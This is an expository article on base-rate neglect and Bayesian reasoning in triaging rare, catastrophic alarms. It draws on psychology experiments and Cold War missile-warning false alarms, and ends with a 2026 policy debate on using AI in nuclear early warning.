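# Base-Rate Neglect in AI Triage of Rare, Catastrophic Signals

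## What an alarm is worth when the event is rare

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to judge how likely an event is from new evidence while giving too little weight to its base rate, which is how often the event occurs among comparable cases. Psychologists named the error in the 1970s. It matters a great deal when the event is both rare and catastrophic, such as a missile attack, a break-in to a hospital's computers or a murder announced in advance, because nearly all alarms for such events are false even when the detector is good. Organisations now give part of the sorting, or triage, of these alarms to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can read reports and alerts and say which deserve attention. A model can go wrong by believing a false alarm or dismissing a real one, and the arithmetic behind both mistakes is the same as for a person.

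### Counting the alarms

Suppose a detector monitors for an event with a base rate of 1 in 1,000,000. Its *sensitivity*, the share of real events that raise an alarm, is 99%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, is 0.1%. If an alarm sounds, how likely is it that the event is real?

Among 100 million cases, 100 are real events, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also gives false alarms for one in a thousand of the 99,999,900 harmless cases, or about 100,000 in total. So only 99 of roughly 100,099 alarms are real, or about 1 in 1,011. The share of alarms that are real is called the *positive predictive value*. It depends as much on where the detector is used as on the detector itself, though people often quote it as a property of the detector alone. If 1 in 100 cases were real, about 91% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

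In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?* (1996), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer described working out how likely a positive result was to be correct as he drove to an HIV test required by the US immigration office. He imagined 10,000 German men. At a base rate of 0.02%, two of them have the virus, and both will most likely test positive. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, about 50 of the others will also test positive. Only 2 of the 52 positives, or about 4%, are real.

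Bayes' rule does the same work without the imaginary crowd. The odds of an event are the probability that it is real divided by the probability that it is not. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the event is real than if it is not. Then

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 999,999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. The posterior odds are 990 to 999,999, about 1 to 1,010, and the *posterior probability* (the probability once base rate and evidence are combined) is 1 in 1,011, as before. The alarm raises the probability of the event almost a thousandfold, but the event is still very unlikely.

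The odds form also shows which improvements to the detector would help. Perfect sensitivity would barely help, because it would raise the likelihood ratio only from 990 to 1,000. Lowering the false-positive rate would help more, since halving it doubles the ratio, but the rate would have to fall to about one in a million, the same as the base rate, before an alarm was as likely to be real as false. The base rate and the false-positive rate also have to refer to the same unit. If a "case" is one sensor reading, taken every minute, this detector will give about 526 false alarms a year, while a real event will occur about once every two years.

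### When a second alarm helps

If a second detector of the same quality also sounds, and the two are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Independent means that once we know whether the event is real, hearing one alarm doesn't help predict the other. The combined ratio is 990 × 990 = 980,100, which raises the probability that the event is real to just under 50%. A third independent alarm would raise it to 99.9%, so a few mediocre detectors can together provide more certainty than a single excellent one.

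The trouble is the condition. For evidence in general, the ratio for two alarms A and B is

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{real})}{P(A \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, \text{real})}{P(B \mid A, \text{harmless})},$$

so the question to ask about B is how probable it is *given that A has already sounded*. Say that half of the harmless cases that trip the first detector also trip the second, because the same glare or the same software fault upsets both. The second alarm then has a ratio of 0.99 / 0.5, about 2, and the probability climbs from 1 in 1,011 to 1 in 511. If the second screen merely repeats the first detector's signal, the ratio is 1 and the extra alarm is worth nothing.

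In a commentary printed next to Gigerenzer's, Lev Ginzburg, Charles Janson and Scott Ferson argued that independence is hard to find in nature, since the best predictor of tomorrow's weather is today's, and a good place to look for food is near where food turned up before. Instrument readings are probably not much more independent. If a sensor takes one reading a minute, a fault that lasts ten minutes will produce ten alarms, which together provide little more evidence than one.

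### The experiments that named the error

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, tested people against Bayes' rule without knowing the likelihood ratio. They told 85 subjects that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and asked for the probability that each of five people, picked at random from the hundred, was an engineer. Another 86 subjects read the same five descriptions but were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. One of the five, Jack, was a careful man of 45 with four children, no interest in politics and a liking for carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. We don't know how much more likely that description is for an engineer than for a lawyer, but this ratio is the same for both groups of subjects, so it cancels when we divide one group's odds by the other's. The odds should therefore differ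 by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44. If subjects who were told of 30 engineers put a man at 50%, those who were told of 70 should have put him at about 84%. The subjects' average estimates were 50% and 55%.

The subjects knew how to use a base rate. For a man they knew nothing about, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. They also read about Dick, who was 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this description to carry no information about his profession, yet the median answer was 50% in both groups. A useless description made the subjects' estimates worse than no description at all, which should concern anyone who reads alerts for a living. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to *representativeness*: people judge how closely the description resembles a typical engineer, and that resemblance does not change with the number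 of engineers in the sample.

People make the same mistake when there is nothing to resemble, so resemblance cannot fully explain it. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, a technical report for the US military's research agency, Maya Bar-Hillel (1977) gave 52 subjects a problem about a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. After a hit-and-run at night, a witness says that the cab was Green, and tests show that this witness gets each colour right 80% of the time. The prior odds for Green are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the posterior odds are 12 to 17 and the probability that the cab was Green is 41%. The subjects' median answer was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy. More than a third gave exactly that answer, and only about one in ten came close to 41%.

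Bar-Hillel proposed that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the more relevant item displace the less relevant one. The witness's report is about the particular cab in question, so it seems more relevant than the city's taxi statistics. The published version, Bar-Hillel (1980), adds that an item can gain relevance by concerning a smaller group or by looking like a cause. To test the idea, Bar-Hillel kept the numbers and changed the story. In one version, a pumping station had two motors, one of them responsible for 85% of past breakdowns, and a fallible gauge indicated the other. The base rate now seemed to describe a faulty motor, and the median answer of 39 subjects was 40%. Another version replaced the witness with the sound of an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs had. The median there was 48%. The effect was weaker across all seven stories of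 this type, where the median for 220 subjects was 60% and the most common answer was still 80%.

Several of the side results matter as much for triage as the main one. When two witnesses of 80% and 70% accuracy both said Green, 24 of 29 subjects answered 75%, the midpoint. Independent witnesses who agree should strengthen each other. Together, these two would justify 90% if there were no base rate to consider, and 62% with the base rate. Averaging ignores both the base rate and the added strength of agreement. Bar-Hillel also recounts an experiment in which Max Hammerton left the base rate out of such a problem and subjects showed no sign of noticing.

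All these problems came as percentages, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, suspected that this made them harder. They had 60 students at the University of Salzburg work through 15 problems, each in two of four versions. In the probability version of a problem about breast cancer, 1% of 40-year-old women who attend screening have the disease, 80% of those with it get a positive mammogram, and so do 9.6% of those without it. In what they called the frequency format (others say natural frequencies), 10 women in 1,000 have the disease, 8 of the 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990. The chance that a woman who tests positive has the disease is 7.8% either way, but with frequencies one only has to see that it is 8 out of 103. Students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with probabilities and 46% with frequencies. A shorter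 version of the problems, which gave the total number of positives directly, raised the figures to 28% and 50%. An answer counted as correct only if the student reached the right number and showed working that led to it.

Later work also finds a gain, though a smaller one. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs that put the success rate at 24% when problems used natural frequencies and 4% when they used probabilities.

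Some of the wrong answers in the Salzburg study were too high and others too low. The most common wrong method was to multiply the base rate by the sensitivity and stop, which gives 0.8% for the mammogram problem instead of the correct 7.8%. As Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out, this method does use the base rate. It leaves out the false-positive rate, and the result is nearly always too low. Someone who reasons this way about a warning of attack will be far too calm. Bar-Hillel found a related tendency with a puzzle about urns of coloured beads. The base rate and the evidence both favoured blue, and the correct answer was 97%, but the most common answer was 75%. Bar-Hillel concluded that an experimenter can make people look too bold or too cautious by varying the strength of the evidence relative to the base rate.

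Medical training does not eliminate base-rate neglect. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners, most of them doctors. One question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with 100% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. The median estimate of the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease was 95%, while the correct answer is about 2%.

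The errors in another part of the same survey had a different cause. One scenario described a man of 65 with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty in passing it. Based on the research evidence, his chance of a urinary infection was 1% or less before any test and no more than about 8% after a positive culture. The median practitioner's estimates were 20% and 80%. Yet the median likelihood ratio implied by the answers was 9, the same as in the research literature, though it varied a good deal between types of practitioner. So the typical respondent gave the test about the right weight but overestimated the chance of infection beforehand, an error that advice to trust tests less would not have addressed.

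### Koehler's objection

By the mid-1990s many textbooks presented it as settled that people ignore base rates. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had oversold the finding. He read the literature as showing that people almost always use base rates, but how much depends on the task. They use them more when they have learned them from experience, when the problem lends itself to counting, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the evidence about the individual case. Some of the evidence comes from the lawyer-engineer problem, where Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, found that subjects neglected base rates less when they could see for themselves that the descriptions were drawn at random.

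A study of hospital doctors also partly supports Koehler. Rottman, Prochaska and Deaño (2016), in *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses*, gave 68 trainee doctors in Chicago five ambiguous case histories rather than word problems. They asked how likely each of several diagnoses was, and only afterwards asked how common each disease was on the doctors' wards. For 21 of 27 diagnoses, the doctors who thought the disease more common also thought it more likely in the patient. Few of these links were statistically significant individually, but the overall pattern was.

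The disagreement is easy to exaggerate. Kahneman and Tversky's 50% and 55% also differed significantly, so their subjects did use the base rate, but far too little. Rottman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether their doctors used it enough. Koehler is right to reject the general claim that people ignore base rates, but people often give them too little weight, most of all in one-off problems where the base rate is a bare statistic presented next to a vivid detail about the case.

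Koehler's other complaint, that base rates in life are ambiguous, unreliable and unstable, is harder to answer. An experimenter can announce that the sample holds 30 engineers, but outside the experiment somebody has to choose a base rate. Gigerenzer ran into this problem on the drive to the HIV test. A man belongs to many groups, each with its own rate of infection, and Bayes' rule does not determine which group to use. For an event that has happened twice or never, the choice may matter more than everything else in the calculation. The base rate of a missile attack could be the rate for all days since 1945 or only for days during a crisis. McCauley (1996), a psychologist who commented on Koehler's article, went further and argued that base rates and case evidence differ only in which comes first. If so, an analyst may count the crisis in the base rate or as evidence, but not both.

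Software can also learn the wrong base rate from its training data. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people sorted fictitious patients into cold, influenza and dengue with the help of a diagnostic program. One version of the program had been trained on data with far too many dengue cases. People using that version became worse at judging when to rely on its advice, and its bias and their own base-rate neglect reinforced each other. The study is small and the users were lay people, but the mechanism is plausible for any model whose training data overrepresents catastrophes.

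### Acting on an alarm one does not believe

A probability does not by itself say what to do. Let *p* be the probability that the event is real, *F* the cost of acting when it is not (the false-alarm cost), and *M* the cost of failing to act when it is (the miss cost). Acting costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and not acting costs *pM*. Acting is the cheaper course when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when

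$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}.$$

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*, which depends only on the *cost ratio*, *M* / *F*. If missing the event is 10,000 times as bad as a needless check, the threshold is 1 in 10,001.

The alarm in the first example raised the probability of the event to about 1 in 1,000, ten times the threshold, so a check is justified. Counting cases leads to the same conclusion. If a check costs one unit, clearing the 100,000 false alarms costs 100,000 units, while catching the 99 real events saves 990,000. Before the alarm, when the probability was 1 in 1,000,000, a check would not have been worth its cost. For rare events, the decision depends almost entirely on one product, prior odds × likelihood ratio × cost ratio. Acting is worthwhile when the product is above 1, and here it is about 9.9.

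So disbelieving an alarm is different from ignoring it. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is famous for judging a missile warning to be false in 1983, but an analyst can be 99.9% sure that an alarm is false and still be obliged to investigate it. Dismissing evidence that one should have followed up is called *over-discounting*, and it is the opposite error to base-rate neglect. It can come from a mistaken belief, as with the students who left out the false-positive rate, or from a correct belief held without considering the consequences of being wrong. It is also hard to detect from ordinary performance figures, since an analyst who closes all 100,099 alarms unread will be right 99.9% of the time and still miss every real event that the detector caught.

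In this formula, *M* should be the loss that acting would prevent. If a check averts only one disaster in twenty, the cost ratio falls from 10,000 to 500, the threshold rises to 1 in 501, and the same alarm no longer justifies a check. *F* may also rise as pointless checks accumulate, because each one takes attention away from the next. The cost ratio is partly a judgement of value, so two analysts who agree on every probability may still disagree about what to do. Koehler likewise argued that one cannot call a decision an error without knowing the decision maker's goals.

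In the survey by Morgan and colleagues, practitioners were told that a patient with symptoms of pneumonia had a negative chest X-ray. They put the chance of pneumonia at 50%, when the evidence supported 10% to 19%, and 72.5% of them would still have prescribed antibiotics. The prescription may still have been reasonable. Someone who correctly put the chance at 15%, and thought untreated pneumonia ten times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics, would also prescribe them, because treatment would be justified at any probability above 9%. Since people with different estimates can make the same decision, anyone who grades an analyst, human or machine, on decisions alone will have difficulty inferring what the analyst believed.

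Different responses to the same alarm have different probability thresholds. A phone call or a look at a second sensor takes little effort, so even a small probability that the alarm is real justifies it. If a mistaken, irreversible counter-attack would be as bad as failing to answer a real attack, the threshold for launching it is 50%; if it would be nine times worse, the threshold is 90%. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the alarm is real easily justifies the phone call, but it is hundreds of times too low to justify the counter-attack.

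The result of the easy check also changes the probability used in the next decision. If the check is a second, independent detector like the first and it doesn't sound, the likelihood ratio is 0.01 / 0.999, or about one hundredth. The probability of the event then drops to around 1 in 101,000, too low to justify another check that takes the same effort. If the second detector does sound, the probability rises to nearly 50%, which is enough to justify almost any reversible precaution but not the counter-attack. The argument for checking first is weaker when time is short, because delay does great harm if the event is real and there may not be time to finish the check before acting.

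### A clean record and the rule of three

Every calculation so far assumed that the false-positive rate is known. In practice, a team has to measure it by running the detector on *n* harmless cases, and a good detector often gives no false alarms. What can the team then conclude about the true rate?

If the true false-positive rate is *r* and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The usual practice is to rule out values of *r* that would make a clean run less likely than 5%. Setting (1 − *r*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, and so

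$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the *rule of three*: no false alarms in *n* harmless cases shows only that the rate is probably below 3/*n*. "Probably" refers to 95% confidence. (Strictly, that is a statement about how often the method works. A Bayesian who began by thinking all rates equally likely would get almost the same limit.)

The limit is severe for rare events. A detector that raises no false alarms in 300 harmless cases could still have a false-positive rate of 1%. With 99% sensitivity, the likelihood ratio could then be as low as 99, and an alarm would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to only about 1 in 10,100. That is just below the threshold of 1 in 10,001, so 300 clean cases are too few to show that an alarm is worth checking. It takes 3,000 clean cases to support the 0.1% rate in the original example, and 3 million to support a rate low enough for an alarm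 to be as likely real as not. The cases must also resemble those the detector will meet in use. A test on quiet days is a poor guide to the false-positive rate during a crisis, and 3,000 near-copies of one harmless case may provide no more evidence than a handful of distinct cases.

The same rule applies to misses, but the bound is looser because *n* is now the number of real events, which is small. A detector that has caught all ten real events so far could still miss up to 26% of future ones (slightly less than 3/*n*, which overstates the limit when *n* is this small). For an event that has never happened, sensitivity can only be estimated from simulations, and the estimate is only as reliable as they are.

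## Missile-warning false alarms, 1979 to 1995

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built a system to detect a nuclear attack in time to respond. No such attack has come, so every alarm was either a mistake or a reaction to something harmless. The officers on duty had minutes to decide whether an alarm was real. The American cases are well documented, but the Soviet and Russian ones are much less so.

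### The American count

After two false alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), described a system with two kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile some minutes later. A natural heat source that triggers a satellite alarm should not appear on radar, so a second alarm is valuable because the two sensors are nearly independent.

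The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian command in Colorado. NORAD passed its analysis to the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. When a signal looked odd, duty officers at these four command posts held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander then thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last stage was a missile attack conference, which included the president.

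| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Officers considered a possible threat about every four days for a year and a half. The missile attack conference had never met. Hart and Goldwater attributed the high numbers to the sensitivity the satellites need to avoid missing a launch, since other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. NORAD estimated that computers and communications equipment also produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody kept a record of it before June 1980.

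The rule of three implies only that, after 147 alarms without an attack, the share of real alarms is probably below 2%. That is a weak limit for an event like a missile attack, and the decades without one were a much better reason to doubt an alarm.

The next two parts cover two of the four threat assessment conferences. The other two had quite different causes. On 3 October 1979, a spent rocket about to fall from low orbit registered on radar as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, at four in the morning. Odom later described wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path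 of one looked unusual. The sensors had correctly detected the launch, but detecting a missile does not establish that an attack is under way.

### A simulated attack on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed the same large Soviet missile attack. NORAD launched ten fighters. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) recounts that the president's airborne command post for nuclear war also took off from its base near Washington, without the president aboard.

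Satellites of that period gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the Soviet Union. Missiles launched from submarines off the American coast would have left only a few minutes, and Gulf News's *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes the displayed attack as coming from a submarine. The alarm lasted six minutes. Staff at the warning centre contacted the radar sites, which showed no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also reports some scepticism from the start, because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. The agreement between the three command posts did not help confirm the attack, because all three were displaying data from the same computer.

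According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. The Archive calls the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. Investigators never found out how the simulation reached the display. After four months of work, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that they could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, records the main remedy, a separate site for developing and testing software.

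This was the most misleading of the American alarms because someone had designed the data to look like an attack. Studying the pattern on the screen more closely would only have made it more convincing, so the officers needed evidence from a separate source.

### The faulty chip, June 1980

An earlier error foreshadowed the next failure. On 28 May 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while the reserve centre's showed 9,000, but the error ended before anyone could act.

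At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, reports that the count soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. SAC's officers also telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 missiles. Twelve minutes after the first signal, the Pentagon's display showed 200 and shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.

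Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had rejected the data within minutes, for three reasons. No satellite or radar had detected anything, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Each was very unlikely in a real attack and quite likely if a machine had failed. The officers could check the satellites and radars at a glance because raw sensor data appeared on the same boards as the computer's output.

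The Pentagon's duty officer had called the threat assessment conference largely to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat, but it still took 32 minutes to close. The conference prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare to fly, and it took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

Three days later NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles appeared again. SAC's crews started their engines again. Investigators traced the trouble to a 46-cent integrated circuit in a device that prepared messages for the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent these posts test messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s, though Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again.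 NORAD changed the format of the test message and gave its own staff a display of its outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feed, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

A well-known story is about either this alarm or the one in November. Odom woke Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June, when the alarm began at 2:26 a.m. The figure of 2,200 also fits, since the June fault scattered 2s among zeros and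 could easily have produced it, but that fault could not have produced 250.

### Petrov and the five missiles, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites, indicated a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false.

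A missile from an American silo would take about half an hour to arrive, but Petrov had to leave time for the people above him. According to PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), he told the Russian news agency TASS that he phoned his superiors after two minutes to say the computer had failed. In other accounts, he did not alert them at all. Soldiers watched monitors for visible signs of a launch, and ground radar would detect real missiles some minutes later. Neither check confirmed the attack. Petrov gave inconsistent accounts of whether he had relied on the soldiers.

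According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because he expected the United States to start a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites and noted that radar had not confirmed the launch.

The likely cause was sunlight reflected off clouds. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the American missile fields and the satellite could line up so that clouds reflected it straight into the sensor. According to a technical analysis on armscontrol.ru, the designers had chosen a grazing angle of view to keep sunlight out of the sensor, but that angle made the reflection possible. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a check. If this explanation is right, the four later "launches" repeated the first error and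 added almost no evidence of an attack.

### The Norwegian research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Andøya, on Norway's north-west coast, to study the northern lights. According to a summary by EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, it rose to 1,453 kilometres in an air corridor that runs from the missile silos of North Dakota to Moscow. To Russian radar operators, its speed and flight path resembled those of a Trident missile from an American submarine.

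A single missile made some military sense, because it might carry a warhead meant to explode high above Russia and blind the radars before the main attack. When the rocket's stages separated, they also looked on radar like a missile releasing several warheads. Russian forces went on alert, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch.

A Trident fired from the Barents Sea could have reached Russia in about ten minutes. Radar crews tracked the object for about eight minutes before they could establish that it was heading out to sea and dismiss the threat. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch, as planned. The radar had worked properly, but the crews lacked the notice that would have identified the rocket. Norway had sent it to Russia's foreign ministry well in advance, and the ministry had not passed it to the military.

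### Petrov's reasoning in numbers

Petrov's reasons are easy to express using Bayes' rule, although he is not known to have calculated anything. All the figures in the table below are illustrative. The prior is the chance that an American attack was under way that night. Nearly 14,000 days had passed since 1945 without one, so by the rule of three, the daily chance was probably below about 1 in 4,600. A prior of 1 in 10,000 is within that limit but still rather high, since that daily chance implies a 3.6% chance of nuclear war over a year.

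| Information | Probability if attack is real | Probability if there is no attack | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | | | 1 in 10,000 |
| Alarm from a new, untrusted system | 90% | 1% | 90 | about 1 in 110 |
| The alarm shows only five missiles | 2% | 80% | 1/40 | about 1 in 4,400 |
| Radar shows nothing when missiles should be in view | 10% | 100% | 1/10 | about 1 in 44,000 |

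The estimated chance of attack is low mainly because the prior is low. If Petrov had ignored the number of missiles, his estimate after the alarm would still have been under 1%. If he had kept the missile count but started by treating attack and no attack as equally likely, his estimate before any radar check would have been 69%. Petrov understandably emphasised the missile count, because it made this alarm unusual, but a count of five would have been a poor reason to dismiss the alarm if attacks were common.

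Distrust of the satellites also mattered. If the system had given a false alarm only once in 10,000 nights instead of once in 100, the alarm alone would have raised the chance of attack to 47%, and the missile count would then have lowered it to 2%.

The radar is a less plausible reason for Petrov's decision. Soviet ground radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so in the first minutes its screen would have been empty whether or not an attack was coming. The empty screen therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 then. If Petrov did decide after two minutes, the radar can have given him little evidence, and its empty screen supported his judgement only later.

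The least certain number in the table is the 2% of real attacks assumed to begin with a handful of missiles. Petrov was trained to expect a massive first strike, but Russian officers in 1995 took seriously the possibility that an attack could open with one missile. If the share were 20%, the likelihood ratio for the missile count would be 1/4 and the chance of attack would be about 1 in 440. That is ten times the figure in the table, but still far too low to justify a launch.

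### The usual lesson

People usually conclude from these incidents that a sensible person placed between the machine and the weapons will recognise a false alarm. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) gives a strong version of this, in which only Petrov's doubts stopped a Soviet launch. This probably overstates his role. The PIR Center, a Russian research institute, objects that the satellite system was in trial operation and not yet connected to the chain of decision. A duty officer reported alarms to a main warning centre, which checked them against other sensors before anything reached the leadership. Another argument is that, because the Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate, its leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions before launching.

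The sceptics are persuasive about Petrov's formal powers, but less so when they call the night routine. Much of the PIR Center's account rests on correspondence with one retired general, and nobody knows what the leadership would have done with a confirmed warning that autumn. The danger of the 1995 rocket launch is also disputed. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age, while Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) found from several sources that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake. Hart and Goldwater flatly denied that the United States had come close to war in June 1980.

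Even if every one of these dismissals was sound, they do not show how often the system and its staff would miss a real attack, because none of the 147 possible threats was one. Hart and Goldwater worried about over-discounting. They praised the controllers for rejecting the false data in June 1980, but asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that happened to follow some stray data. They noted "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were wrong. Brown shared the worry, and told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote after the November alarm that he was disturbed by complacency about false alerts.

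The prior also changes with political tension. Calm made officers sceptical in November 1979, but the September 1983 alarm came three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner. A US intelligence report quoted by The World concluded that Soviet leaders believed Washington was seeking an advantage that might allow a nuclear first strike. If Petrov had shared that fear and set the prior at 1 in 100, an alarm showing five missiles would have meant a 2% chance of attack. With the more reliable satellites as well, the chance would have been 69%. His conclusion that the alarm was probably false would still hold after either change alone, but not after both. The political scientist Scott Sagan makes the same point about the American alarms: during a serious confrontation, or if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the fault, officials might have been jumpier and launched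 the bombers.

Attacks are more likely in a crisis, so an officer has reason to use a higher prior than in peacetime. Keeping the peacetime rate would neglect relevant information, but nobody knows how much more likely an attack becomes.

In 1980, SAC helped protect the United States by acting before it was convinced of an attack. Brown explained that SAC started its bombers' engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers still on the ground might not survive an attack. This step had a low threshold for action and was easy to reverse. Its risk is uncertain, however, because an adversary may be watching. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond in kind, and an official would not rule it out. In a crisis, one side can take the other's precaution as evidence of an attack. Hart and Goldwater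 recommended separating the job of judging whether an attack is under way from the job of responding to it.

### The 2026 debate on AI in early warning

As the United States modernises its nuclear command systems, specialists disagree about whether AI would make false alarms rarer or more dangerous. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes how AI could make them rarer. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of past launches. AI might also recognise unusual sensor readings as a sign of faulty equipment, which Agahi considers especially useful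 because many nuclear false alarms have had technical causes.

Applied to the old incidents, these proposals give mixed results. Comparing signatures might well have helped in 1983, when the satellite system mistook reflected sunlight for a rocket motor. It would not have helped with the faulty chip in June 1980, because the sensors were working and the error arose in the messages sent afterwards. It could have made the false alarm of November 1979 worse, because the simulated data were meant to resemble an attack. In 1995 the software would have correctly identified a large rocket, but the radar crews lacked the launch notice from the foreign ministry. A language model that searched official messages for a matching notice could conceivably have found it in time, provided that it had access to them.

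Agahi also cautions that AI may be good at detecting a launch but poor at judging whether it is a threat, because that depends on political and military context the system may lack. As a warning from conventional war, Agahi cites the American strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. In Agahi's account, the strike relied on AI-generated assessments without proper verification of the intelligence behind them.

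Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October, that current systems could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, accelerating escalation and flooding decision-makers with information during a crisis. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a set of slides for a November 2025 conference, Lin (2025) noted that adding AI to an application does not necessarily improve or harm it, and that the different functions of nuclear command call for different uses of AI.

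In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams doubts that human control of the final decision, a safeguard nearly everyone accepts, means much if decision-makers depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has shortened the time for decisions so much that they need it to keep up. AI already supports intelligence analysis and targeting, so it can shape how leaders interpret a warning long before anyone decides whether to launch. Keating (2026) makes a similar case in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, observing that when people imagine the human in control, they presumably have someone like Petrov in mind.

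Both camps accept that AI can process data faster, but they disagree about what commanders will do with the minutes saved. In 1995, two more minutes of tracking time would have been welcome. But if a faster system leads commanders to expect a faster decision, there will be no extra minutes, and operators may skip the check they could have made in that time.

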